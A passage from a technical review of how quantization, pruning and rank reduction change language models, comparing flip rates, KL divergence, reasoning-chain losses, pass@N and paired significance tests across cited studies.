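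Almeida Felicio counts a flip wherever the most probable token changes, whether or not either token is correct, while Dutta and colleagues count one only when an answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A long solution can contain many changed tokens and still reach the same final number, so the two studies' flip rates aren't comparable.

The share of top tokens that changed, divided by total variation, had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.05 therefore means that roughly 5% of top tokens change. This ratio isn't mathematically guaranteed, because a token can fall from 0.98 to 0.60 and still be the top choice, while a much smaller shift can reverse a near-tie. The typical copy also had only 16% as many changes as the proven upper bound allows. Almeida Felicio found that adding simulated noise of equal size to all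 the logits gives nearly the same ratio, which suggests that most compression methods affect a model's top tokens much as random noise does.

KL divergence is harder to convert. Flips grew roughly as its square root:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. A small shift in the logits changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the shift's size, while KL divergence grows with the square of that size, as in the half-variance formula. Halving the KL divergence therefore removes only about 29% of the flips. Versions of Gemma 3 that Google trained for 4-bit use had 29–57% of the KL divergence of ordinary 4-bit versions, but 55–77% of the flips.

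The factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across models and texts. At a KL divergence of 0.04 nats, this range corresponds to 2.6% to 11.3% of tokens. Most of the variation comes from averaging KL divergence over tokens before taking the square root. If each of 100 tokens has a KL divergence of 0.01, the average is 0.01 and the average of the square roots is 0.1. If one token has 1.0 and the rest have 0, the average is still 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.01. GSM8K solutions resemble the second case, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

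For copies of one model tested on the same text, ranking by KL divergence gave almost the same order as ranking by flips. When Almeida Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, KL divergence was lower for the copy with more flips in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation. KL figures from two papers are therefore a poor basis for comparing their methods.

Some of these rules failed on computer code. Almeida Felicio registered predictions for eight of the models before generating Python solutions with them. The predicted ratio of flips to total variation held in all eight, at 0.98 to 1.05. But the prediction that different compression methods would share one KL curve failed in all eight, and a prediction of $\kappa$ failed in five. In a second test on three new models, the ratio of flips to total variation fell below its predicted range on code for two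 of them, with a median of 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo.

The square-root rule also stops holding under heavy compression. It is reliable up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, a range that includes most 4-bit models. With 2-bit weights, 94–100% of top tokens changed, so flips could hardly increase further.

### Distance without direction

Total variation and KL divergence do not depend on which answer is correct. If a model's probabilities for two options go from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.45 and 0.55, total variation is 0.10 and KL divergence is 0.02 nats. The model loses a correct answer and NLL rises by 0.20 nats if the first option is right, but it gains a correct answer and NLL falls by the same amount if the second is.

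Real models can differ just as sharply in accuracy at the same KL divergence from the original. Almeida Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B on GSM8K, each with a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same share of changed tokens. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the two aspects with an identity. If $V$ of $N$ results change between right and wrong, and a fraction $f$ of those changes are improvements, then

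$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

If 100 of 1,000 answers change between right and wrong, the score rises by two points when 60 of the changes are improvements and falls by two points when only 40 are. The researchers tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, on tasks such as programming, mathematics and following instructions. The table gives rank correlations with KL divergence measured on Wikipedia text.

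| KL divergence against | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all versions | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Average score, versions close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Number of changed results, versions close to the original | +0.94 | +0.55 |

Among versions close to the original, KL divergence tracked how many results changed but not whether the score rose or fell. The lack of correlation with the score is partly due to how Nikolić and colleagues defined "close", because they set the cutoff where the correlation stopped being significant. They found similar correlations, −0.07 and −0.23, among versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, but that selection also weakens any correlation by narrowing the range of scores.

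A test on individual programming tasks avoids this problem. It used tasks that exactly one of two quantized versions of Qwen had solved, and for each task it picked the version with the lower KL divergence on that task. In five such comparisons, this method picked the successful version only 42–49% of the time, no better than chance.

Among the more heavily damaged versions, larger distances did correlate with lower scores (−0.80 and −0.94). A very large KL divergence is therefore a good warning sign, even though the formula doesn't distinguish harm from improvement.

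Dutta and colleagues defend measures of distance on other grounds. They argue that a compressed model should replace the original without users noticing, so any change counts against it, including a correction. They also report that larger models with more flips on MMLU tended to score worse on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten. Llama 2 70B fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23 under the six schemes. But the model that scored 7.23, compressed with 8-bit GPTQ, flipped only 0.26% of the MMLU answers, so some of the drop may be noise in the grading. Llama 2 13B rose from 6.52 to 6.81 under 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization despite flipping 8.1%, and Dutta and colleagues attribute that gain to such noise.

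The defence doesn't apply when the aim is a better model. LASER raised GPT-J's accuracy on CounterFact by 10.9 points, which required changing at least 10.9% of the answers. To recognise that as an improvement, researchers have to count the answers that became right separately from those that became wrong, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

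## Reasoning written out in steps

A model makes one prediction per question when it picks from a list of options, but hundreds or thousands when it writes a chain of thought first. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so if quantization changes one early token, the rest of the solution can change too. This may help explain why so many answers flipped on GSM8K. Researchers also have to choose which of these tokens to include in the loss, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

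### The probability of an answer over all chains

A model can reach the same answer $y$ to a question $x$ through many different chains $c$. The probability that it ends up at $y$ is a sum over all of them:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose a question asks for 15% of 80, and a model can write only three chains:

| Chain | Probability of the chain | Probability of "12" after it | Product |
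|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 × 80 = 12 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.294 |
| 10% is 8, 5% is 4, 8 + 4 = 12 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.594 |
| A chain with a mistake in it | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The sum is 0.889, so the model is right 89% of the time if it samples each token in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding follows only one chain. If the mistaken chain had a probability of 0.40 and the two sound ones 0.30 each, the sum would be about 0.60, but greedy decoding would give the wrong answer, assuming the first token determines which chain the model writes.

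A real model has far too many possible chains to sum over, so *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) estimates the sum from a sample of chains.

### Three different losses

The first loss is on the answer after the model's own chain. The second is on the answer when the model has to give it immediately, with no chain. The third is on the tokens of a reference solution, such as one from a textbook. To calculate it, researchers feed the model the reference solution one token at a time and record the probability it gives to each next token. This is called teacher forcing, because the model always continues from the reference text, even where it would have written something else. For a reference solution of $T$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_T$, the loss is

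$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

The three losses can differ greatly for the same model and question. Suppose the model above gives "12" a probability of 0.20 without a chain, and the reference solution multiplies 80 by 0.15.

| Loss | Probability | Total loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after the model's own chain (8 + 4) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answer with no chain | 0.20 | 1.61 |
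| Reference solution, including the answer | 0.294 | 1.22 |

A model that solves the problem by another valid route has a high third loss. Suppose compression changes the probabilities of the three chains from 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 to 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03. The model now answers correctly 96% of the time instead of 89%, but its loss on the reference solution rises from 1.22 to 3.02 nats because it rarely multiplies by 0.15. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that most reasoning problems have many possible solution paths, so such cases should be common.

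### Scoring the answer or the reasoning

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) measured the first two losses on GSM8K problems for four models. Two are ordinary instruction-following models, and the other two learned to reason from the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Answer loss after the chain | Rise when the chain is removed |
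|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.00020 | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0036 | 1.24 |

The typical probability of an answer token is between 0.19 and 0.29 without the chain and between 0.996 and 0.9999 after it. The loss after the chain is so low because the chain normally ends by stating the answer, which the model then only has to copy. Mishra also used only chains that had led to the right answer. After a chain with a mistake in it, the loss on the correct answer could be very high.

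A loss this close to zero is a poor measure of how well a model reasons, and Mishra found that it is also a poor guide to pruning. Mishra ranked attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, by replacing each head's output with its average and measuring how much the loss rose. Mishra then removed the heads whose replacement raised the loss least. One ranking used the loss on the answer tokens after the reasoning, and another used the loss on the reasoning tokens.

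For each model, Mishra chose how many heads to remove so that pruning guided by reasoning tokens left about half the original accuracy. On the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, this meant removing 40 and 44 of the 336 heads. Removing the same number by the answer-token ranking lowered accuracy by a further 27.6 points in the distilled model (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 37.3) and 32.2 points in the other (26.4 to 38.6). The original accuracies were 63% and 74%, so this left accuracy close to zero. The answer-token ranking did worse in all five repetitions for both models.

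Mishra attributes the damage to the near-zero loss. In the distilled 1.5B model, a single head received 97% of the total importance, so the order of the others was close to arbitrary. But the near-zero loss can't fully explain the damage, because Mishra also ranked heads by the loss on the answer with no reasoning chain, which is far from zero, and this did just as badly. It was 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than using the reasoning tokens. More likely, both answer-based rankings fail because their losses don't cover the intermediate steps, which the model has to write correctly to reach the answer.

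*Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (2025) supports using reasoning tokens with a different kind of pruning. Standard methods that adjust the remaining weights using only prompts as sample text greatly reduced the accuracy of reasoning models. Adding the model's own chains of thought to the sample text prevented much of that loss.

Mishra recommends judging pruned reasoning models by accuracy because loss and accuracy can disagree, but the evidence for this is thin. The two measures agreed in the distilled 1.5B model, where pruning by answer tokens lowered accuracy and raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18 nats. That increase multiplies perplexity by 24, although Mishra writes in the abstract that perplexity barely moves.

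Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the only model in which the pruning method with the lower loss also had the lower accuracy. Pruning by answer tokens gave 0.35 nats lower loss on reasoning tokens but 20.5 points lower accuracy. With three repetitions, the accuracy difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07, with an interval from 7.4 points higher to 38.4 points lower). In the distilled 7B model, pruning by answer tokens was slightly better on both measures, but the accuracy difference changed sign between repetitions.

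### One decisive token in a long solution

Averaging negative log-likelihood over a long solution can hide the one token that makes the solution fail. Suppose we score two models on the same correct solution of 1,000 tokens. The first gives 999 tokens a probability of 0.99 but gives the decisive one, perhaps a minus sign, only 0.01. The second gives every token 0.97.

| | First model | Second model |
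|---|---|---|
| Loss on 999 tokens | 10.04 | 30.43 |
| Loss on the decisive token | 4.61 | 0.03 |
| **Average loss per token** | **0.0146** | **0.0305** |

The first model has less than half the average loss, but under greedy decoding it gets the sign wrong while the second writes the whole solution correctly. As its lower loss implies, the first model is more likely to reproduce these exact 1,000 tokens when sampling. But most of the other tokens the second model could sample may be harmless changes of wording, and the loss counts them the same way as a wrong sign.

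One response is to give some tokens more weight. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) takes a solution written by a leading model, drops the final answer, and weights a small model's loss on each token by the leading model's confidence in it. This reduces the penalty for wording to which the leading model assigned low confidence. It doesn't remove dilution, since a decisive token with full weight is still one of 1,000 tokens in the average. Veličković and colleagues discuss another approach, LongPPL, which calculates perplexity over far fewer tokens.

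### A theorem about copying errors

A model writing out a solution often has to copy numbers from the question and from its own earlier lines. Veličković and colleagues prove that a copying error can have almost no effect on the average loss. In their task, a model reads a string of 0s and 1s and writes it out again.

Suppose the model can copy the first $N$ bits of some endless string correctly for every $N$, always giving the right bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. Then, for any small number $\epsilon$ and every large enough $N$, there is another string of $N$ bits that the model miscopies even though its average loss on that string is below

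$$-\ln(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, $\gamma$ is 0, and the loss on the miscopied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof changes a single bit of the first string. An earlier theorem shows that the transformers it covers give almost the same probabilities after two inputs of equal length if the inputs end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough share of their positions. One bit is a tiny share of a very long string, so the model writes out the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. That mistake adds a large but bounded amount to the total negative log-likelihood, which is then divided by $N$ to get the average. If the lowest probability the model can give is $10^{-10}$, for example, the mistake adds at most about 23 nats to the total, or 0.0023 nats per bit over 10,000 bits.

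The theorem assumes greedy decoding, a minimum probability, and a transformer that predicts each token from the preceding ones. The model's position encoding must also meet a technical condition called compactness, as most current methods do. The theorem proves only that such strings exist, not that they are common or how long they must be for a given model. It also applies to both original and compressed models, so it can't show which makes more copying errors.

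Veličković and colleagues checked the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, using strings of zeros and the same strings with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, while the losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early stop.

### When the model continues from its own mistakes

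Teacher forcing can also hide errors that build up. Because the model continues from the reference text, an early mistake cannot affect its later predictions. In normal use, the model continues from its own output. This difference between training and use is called exposure bias.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* that quantization makes this bias worse. They quantized three Qwen3 models to 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight, then trained them to match the original models' probabilities on fixed texts. The table shows how much of the original score the quantized models kept on average.

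| Test | Typical length of the original's answer | Score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sets of short questions with listed options | No text written | 86% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 130 tokens | 59% |
| GSM8K | 130 tokens | 56% |
| MATH-500 | 410 tokens | 27% |
| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 3,200 tokens | 16% |

The first row makes the contrast look larger than it is. Before the extra training, the quantized models scored zero on every test that required writing but still got about 35% on the short questions, presumably by guessing. Counting only the score above that level, the trained models kept about 60%, much the same as on MBPP and GSM8K. Guessing can't explain the further drop on MATH-500 and AMC23, though those problems are harder as well as longer.

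The models' output gives more direct evidence. On MATH-500, the smallest model at 2.79 bits reached the token limit in 95% of its answers, compared with 27% for the original, and 70% ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12%. Chen, Liu and colleagues then trained it on solutions it had written itself, guided by the probabilities of a larger unquantized model, Qwen3-1.7B. The share ending in repetition fell to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the original's 27.2%. This stage also rewarded correct answers, so the improvement doesn't come only from training on the model's own solutions.

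A rough calculation shows how such errors can build up with little effect on the loss. If each token has a 0.1% chance of starting an error that the model can't recover from, the model has an 88% chance of getting through 130 tokens without one, a 66% chance for 410 tokens and a 4% chance for 3,200 tokens. But lowering each reference token's probability by a relative 0.1% raises the average loss by just 0.001 nats.

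*A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) gives the same reason why reasoning can get visibly worse when perplexity hardly changes. Perplexity may predict lost accuracy better when answers are short. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested factual questions that need no chain of thought and found that perplexity correctly ranked 33 of 34 pairs of quantization settings by lost accuracy.

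### Which tokens quantization changes

Quantization affects some tokens in a reasoning chain more than others. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with its 3-bit AWQ version on MATH-500. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and the average chain grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens.

On the same text, the per-token KL divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions was highest at words that open a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest at mathematical symbols and formatting. The divergence had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original model's entropy, so the predictions changed most where the original's were already uncertain.

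In 139 of its 265 wrong answers (52%), the quantized model had reached the correct solution and then abandoned it or never committed to it, compared with 19 of 72 (26%) for the original. GPT-5 classified the errors, after the researchers had adjusted its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. Excessive doubt of this kind accounts for about three fifths of the additional failures. Other errors increased from 53 to 126.

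To test whether the words of doubt were a cause, Lotfi and colleagues lowered the logits of 50 of them as the model wrote. This reduced the number of abandoned solutions by up to 58% in the 3-bit model. Across five models, chains became 12–23% shorter on average, and accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. Lowering the logits of random tokens had no consistent effect, and lowering those of the tokens with the lowest KL divergence made chains longer and answers worse.

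The loss on the correct answer, measured after the reasoning chain, would be misleading for a model that keeps writing until it reaches the token limit. If the chain has already stated the right answer, that answer may be easy to predict from the text, even though the model never gives it as a final answer.

### Quantized reasoning models with both measures

In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) report a clear case in which loss and reasoning accuracy diverge. They quantized a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model to a 4-bit format, then tried to repair it with either ordinary retraining, which minimises the loss on reference answers, or distillation, which minimises the KL divergence from the original model. They measured loss and KL divergence on about 8 million tokens of held-out examples from the original model's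 training data.

| Version | Loss | KL divergence | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.408 | 0 | 46.0% | 95.8% | 66.5% |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.408 | 0.311 | 41.5% | 94.3% | 63.3% |
| Distillation | 0.416 | 0.004 | 45.6% | 94.6% | 64.5% |

The distilled model did better than the one given ordinary retraining on all three benchmarks, by 4.1 points on the AIME 2025 competition problems, even though only the retrained model matched the original's loss. The retrained model matched that loss without matching the original's predictions. Retraining changed many probabilities, and the changes favoured the reference tokens just enough to offset the KL divergence of 0.311 nats.

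AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, though Xin and colleagues ran each one 48 times. They also chose each version from ten candidates by its average benchmark score, so both sets of scores may be slightly too high. Ordinary retraining did more harm to a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by trial and error. Its AIME 2025 accuracy was 63.5% before quantization, 58.7% after it, 46.1% after retraining and 62.0% after distillation. Xin and colleagues didn't report the loss for that model.

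A weaker case comes from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ParoQuant*. They compared two ways of quantizing both the weights and activations of Qwen3 8B to a 4-bit format:

| Method | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Short benchmarks | Reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR-GPTQ | 6.99 | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| ParoQuant | 6.75 | 69.6% | 61.4% |

ParoQuant has better perplexity and scores higher on the short benchmarks, but lower on those that require long chains of reasoning. The 1.1-point gap on the reasoning benchmarks could easily be noise, because two of the four have only 30 problems each. Liang and colleagues also measured perplexity on the base model and reasoning on the instruction-tuned version, so the two results are for different models. With another 4-bit format, three methods ranked in the same order by perplexity as by reasoning accuracy.

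### Several attempts at the same problem

Some systems generate many solutions and check them, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. What matters then is whether at least one attempt is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of success in $N$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

For a single problem, a higher $p$ always helps. Over several problems, pass@1 and pass@$N$ can rank models differently, depending on how the probability is spread. Adapting an example from Chen, Raventós and colleagues, take two models and two problems:

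| | Confident model | Hedging model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answers | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Average loss | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 10% |
| pass@64 | 74% | 99.9% |

The confident model is much better with one attempt and much worse with 64, while the losses are almost equal.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained Llama 3 8B on 12,000 mathematics problems with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The model answered without a chain of thought, and they tested it on 500 other problems after each pass through the training data.

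| Passes through the data | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) rose throughout, but accuracy over about 4,000 attempts fell by almost 20 points. If every problem had the same chance of success, the improvement in pass@1 would have raised pass@16 from 51% to 71%. Pass@16 fell instead, which means the model had concentrated its correct answers on fewer problems. Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that the model had also become much more confident in its first choices, most of which were wrong, so further attempts often repeated the same mistake.

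The effect was milder when they trained the model on written solutions. Between the first and fifth epochs, pass@1 rose from 4.3% to 9.9% and pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 60.9%. Pass@64 was 61.7% after the third epoch, but the later drop of 0.8 points is about the size of the sampling error.

They also tried a training loss that directly rewards success in $N$ attempts:

$$-\ln\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big)$$

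Once the model is likely to solve a problem within $N$ attempts, this loss does little to make it more confident. With $N = 64$ and written solutions, five epochs of training with this loss gave a pass@64 of 64.3% and a pass@1 of 7.8%, compared with 60.9% and 9.9% for ordinary training. Compression that makes a model more confident could have the same effect as ordinary training, raising accuracy in one attempt while lowering it over many, but Chen, Raventós and colleagues didn't test compressed models.

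## Testing a claim about a compressed model's reasoning

Several steps lie between a compressed model's higher score on a reasoning benchmark and the conclusion that it reasons better. At each step, something other than reasoning could explain the score.

### From a higher score to better reasoning

| Step in the argument | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The compressed model is more accurate | Chance, or selection of the luckiest of many edits | A paired test on questions that played no part in the search |
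| It gets more answers right | It gives the same answers in a form that the scorer recognises | Scoring content and format separately |
| It tells right options from wrong ones better | The edit removed a bias towards one label | Area under the ROC curve, or shuffled options |
| It works the answers out | It recalls facts more easily | Questions that supply every fact needed |
| It would do the same on other problems | The edit suits one benchmark or prompt | A second benchmark and reworded prompts |

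Picking the best of many edits can produce a sizeable apparent gain in accuracy even if none of them helps. Suppose 500 edits have no effect on true accuracy, and each measured change has a standard error of one point. If the errors are independent, the best of the 500 will appear to be about three points better than the original. Real edits resemble one another, so their errors are correlated and the apparent gain is usually smaller. Testing the selected edit on new questions removes this bias.

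Whether recalling a fact counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition. Chen, Bruna and Bietti count completing "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of" as reasoning, because the model has to combine the person with the relation instead of following "of" with a common word such as "the". LASER's gain on CounterFact is a gain in reasoning by that definition, but not if reasoning means working through several steps.

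A task can also supply the facts it asks about. Wang and Bagci gave models twelve pairs of keys and three-digit codes in the prompt and asked for one of the codes. An answer's frequency in a large training corpus hardly predicted whether a damaged model still got it right (a median rank correlation of 0.08). The correlation was 0.42 for capital cities, which the model has to recall. If an edit improves recall but not performance on tasks that supply the facts, better reasoning is an unlikely explanation.

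### A paired test of the difference

When two models answer the same questions, we can subtract their scores question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the standard error of the average difference from the individual differences $d_i$:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar{d})^2}$$

For accuracy, $d_i$ is 1 if compression corrected the answer, −1 if it spoiled it and 0 otherwise. With $b$ corrected and $c$ spoiled answers, this gives

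$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose compression corrects 60 of 1,000 answers and makes 40 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points with a standard error of $\sqrt{99.6}/1000$, or about 1.0 point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 4 points.

If accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, treating the two scores as independent instead of paired would double the standard error, to 2.0 points. Pairing therefore reduces the standard error as much as quadrupling the number of questions would. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general practice because it requires nothing extra.

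The two accuracies alone aren't enough for this calculation. A gain of 2 points has a standard error of 0.4 points if compression corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, but 2.2 points if it corrected 260 and spoiled 240.

McNemar's test uses only the answers that flipped. If compression were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, at least 60 of the 100 flips would be corrections 2.8% of the time, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 5.7% of the time. The exact test therefore falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level, although the approximate interval just excludes zero. More questions would be needed to tell whether compression corrects more answers than it spoils.

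*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided version of the exact test to detect harm from compression, and reports that most compression papers give only accuracy estimates. *Damage Predicts Recovery* uses the exact test, but runs it separately for each task without adjusting for the number of tests. With ten independent tasks and no real effects, testing each task at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

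### Rank reduction on GSM8K

Chen, Bruna and Bietti also tested rank reduction on GSM8K. In each of three models, they reduced one late feed-forward output matrix to 2% of its original rank. The matrix was in layer 28 of 32 for Microsoft's Phi-3 and layer 27 of 32 for the two Llama models. They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, which is normally eight. The table gives accuracy before and after the reduction.

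| Worked examples | Phi-3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 44.7% → 46.1% | 72.6% → 73.6% |
| 2 | 72.2% → 74.4% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 74.7% → 75.6% |
| 4 | 78.2% → 77.0% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 78.5% → 77.7% |
| 8 | 82.7% → 82.3% | 56.0% → 53.8% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

The edit raised accuracy in all six comparisons with one or two examples and lowered it in all six with four or eight.

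Chance can't explain Phi-3's gain of 10.1 points. If the experiment used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the gain is more than five standard errors, even without pairing the two models' answers by question. The base Llama model's gain of 1.4 points is about 18 questions. It would be significant only if fewer than about 7% of answers flipped between right and wrong, but Dutta and colleagues found flip rates of 12% or more on this benchmark under quantization. The same model's loss of 2.2 points with eight examples would be significant if fewer than about 17% flipped.

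A gain that vanishes with more examples doesn't require any new ability. The original Phi-3 solves 82.7% of the problems with eight examples, far more than the edited model solves with one. The original weights already contained the ability to solve these problems, but a single example often wasn't enough for the model to use it. Across the three models, those that gain more from editing when given one example also gain more from additional examples. Going from one example to eight raises the original Phi-3's accuracy by 26.7 points, the base Llama's by 11.3 and the instruction-tuned Llama's by 7.1.

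Chen, Bruna and Bietti suggest that the edit promotes reasoning from the context, "perhaps by removing spurious distributional associations". This would extend their explanation of the "Madrid" example, in which the edit suppressed a generic word. It can also explain why the gain vanishes. Eight examples may give the model enough information to override its tendency to predict generic words, so that suppressing this tendency no longer helps and only the damage from the edit remains.

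The rival explanation is that the edit and the extra examples both help the model write its answers in the expected form. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that the form of the answer greatly affects scores on GSM8K. Common evaluation software scored the last number in the output as the answer, but models prompted without examples often put the answer inside a formatting command that draws a box around it. After the researchers corrected the scorer, prompts without examples did better than every other setting. They conclude that the examples mainly taught the format.

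*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) found something similar in older models. Worked examples from a commonsense test greatly improved accuracy on mathematics problems with the same multiple-choice format, but helped much less on arithmetic problems with a different answer format. Format was not the only factor, because both results were worse than prompting the model to reason in steps without examples.

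Both explanations predict that the gain will shrink as examples are added, so the pattern in the table doesn't distinguish between them. Reading the one-example outputs could show which is right. If the original Phi-3's answers marked wrong often contain the correct result in a form that the scorer missed, the gain comes mostly from formatting. If they contain faulty steps that the edited model gets right, the case for improved reasoning is stronger. Repeating the test with different single examples would also show how much the gain depends on the example chosen.

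Even a gain limited to short prompts may be useful because, as Chen, Bruna and Bietti point out, longer prompts take more computation to process.

### From an unchanged score to preserved reasoning

Unchanged accuracy does not by itself show that reasoning survived compression, partly because the test may be too small to detect a loss. If compression corrects 50 of 1,000 answers and spoils 50 others, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −2 to +2 percentage points. A non-significant difference is therefore not evidence that the models are equally good.

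To support a claim of no loss, researchers can decide in advance how large a drop would matter and then show that the confidence interval for the measured difference excludes it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such bounds, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model. If 10% of answers flip and the measured difference is zero, an interval of ±1 point requires about 3,800 questions, while GSM8K's 1,319 questions would give ±1.7 points.

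Better formatting, the removal of a label bias or easier recall can also hide a loss of reasoning by adding about as many right answers as compression removes. Using sample text from the benchmark when compressing the model can have a similar effect. Von Rad and colleagues quantized Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits with AWQ, first with the usual sample text and then with training questions from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge.

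| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 30.2% | 79.1% |
| AWQ, usual sample text | 73.3% | 22.0% | 79.2% |
| AWQ, reasoning sample text | 77.9% | 21.6% | 72.5% |

The last version's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 8.6 points, about three standard errors, even though the sample text included MATH questions. Someone who tested it only on GSM8K, which has easier problems, would have concluded that it preserved the model's reasoning or slightly improved it.

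The benchmark may also require too little reasoning to test the claim. A model can keep its MMLU score by recalling facts, and if it was guessing before compression, its accuracy can't fall much further. An unchanged score supports the claim only for tasks that the original model did well on and couldn't have done well on by recall or guessing.

### Why the loss needs its own interval

A significant change in accuracy says nothing about whether the change in loss is significant, because the two vary differently from question to question. For the loss, the paired difference on question $i$ is

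$$d_i = \ln p_i - \ln q_i$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the original and compressed models give to the correct answer. A positive value means that the loss rose. Miller's formula for the standard error applies to these differences too, but they have no upper limit, so a few questions can determine the average.

Suppose that compression lowers the loss by 0.05 nats on 995 of 1,000 questions and raises it by 12 nats on the other five. Those five questions change the average from a decrease of 0.05 nats to an increase of 0.010 nats, with a standard error of 0.027.

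A small test can miss such questions. If they make up 0.5% of all questions, a random sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none. In that case, the average loss would appear to fall by exactly 0.05 nats with a standard error of zero, and resampling the same 200 questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

Researchers should keep the extreme values, because these may be the kind of confident mistakes that matter most to users. They can report the median change next to the mean and say how much of the mean comes from the most extreme 1% of questions. Here the median change is −0.05 nats, so the rise in the mean isn't typical.

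### The four joint outcomes

Once both changes are larger than the noise, their directions narrow down the possible causes. In the table, "loss" means the NLL of the correct answer over the whole vocabulary, measured on the same questions as accuracy.

| Accuracy | Loss | Likely causes | Measurement that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Better ranking of the options, a removed label bias, or less competition from generic words | Area under the ROC curve for label bias; option-normalised loss for generic words |
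| Up | Up | More overconfidence, less probability on the listed options, or very large losses on a few questions | Loss after temperature fitting; option mass; changes on individual questions |
| Down | Down | Less overconfidence, or more probability on the listed options, despite worse choices | Loss after temperature fitting; option-normalised loss |
| Down | Up | Lost knowledge or reasoning, a new label bias, or failure to follow the format | Area under the ROC curve; accuracy when any output containing the answer counts |

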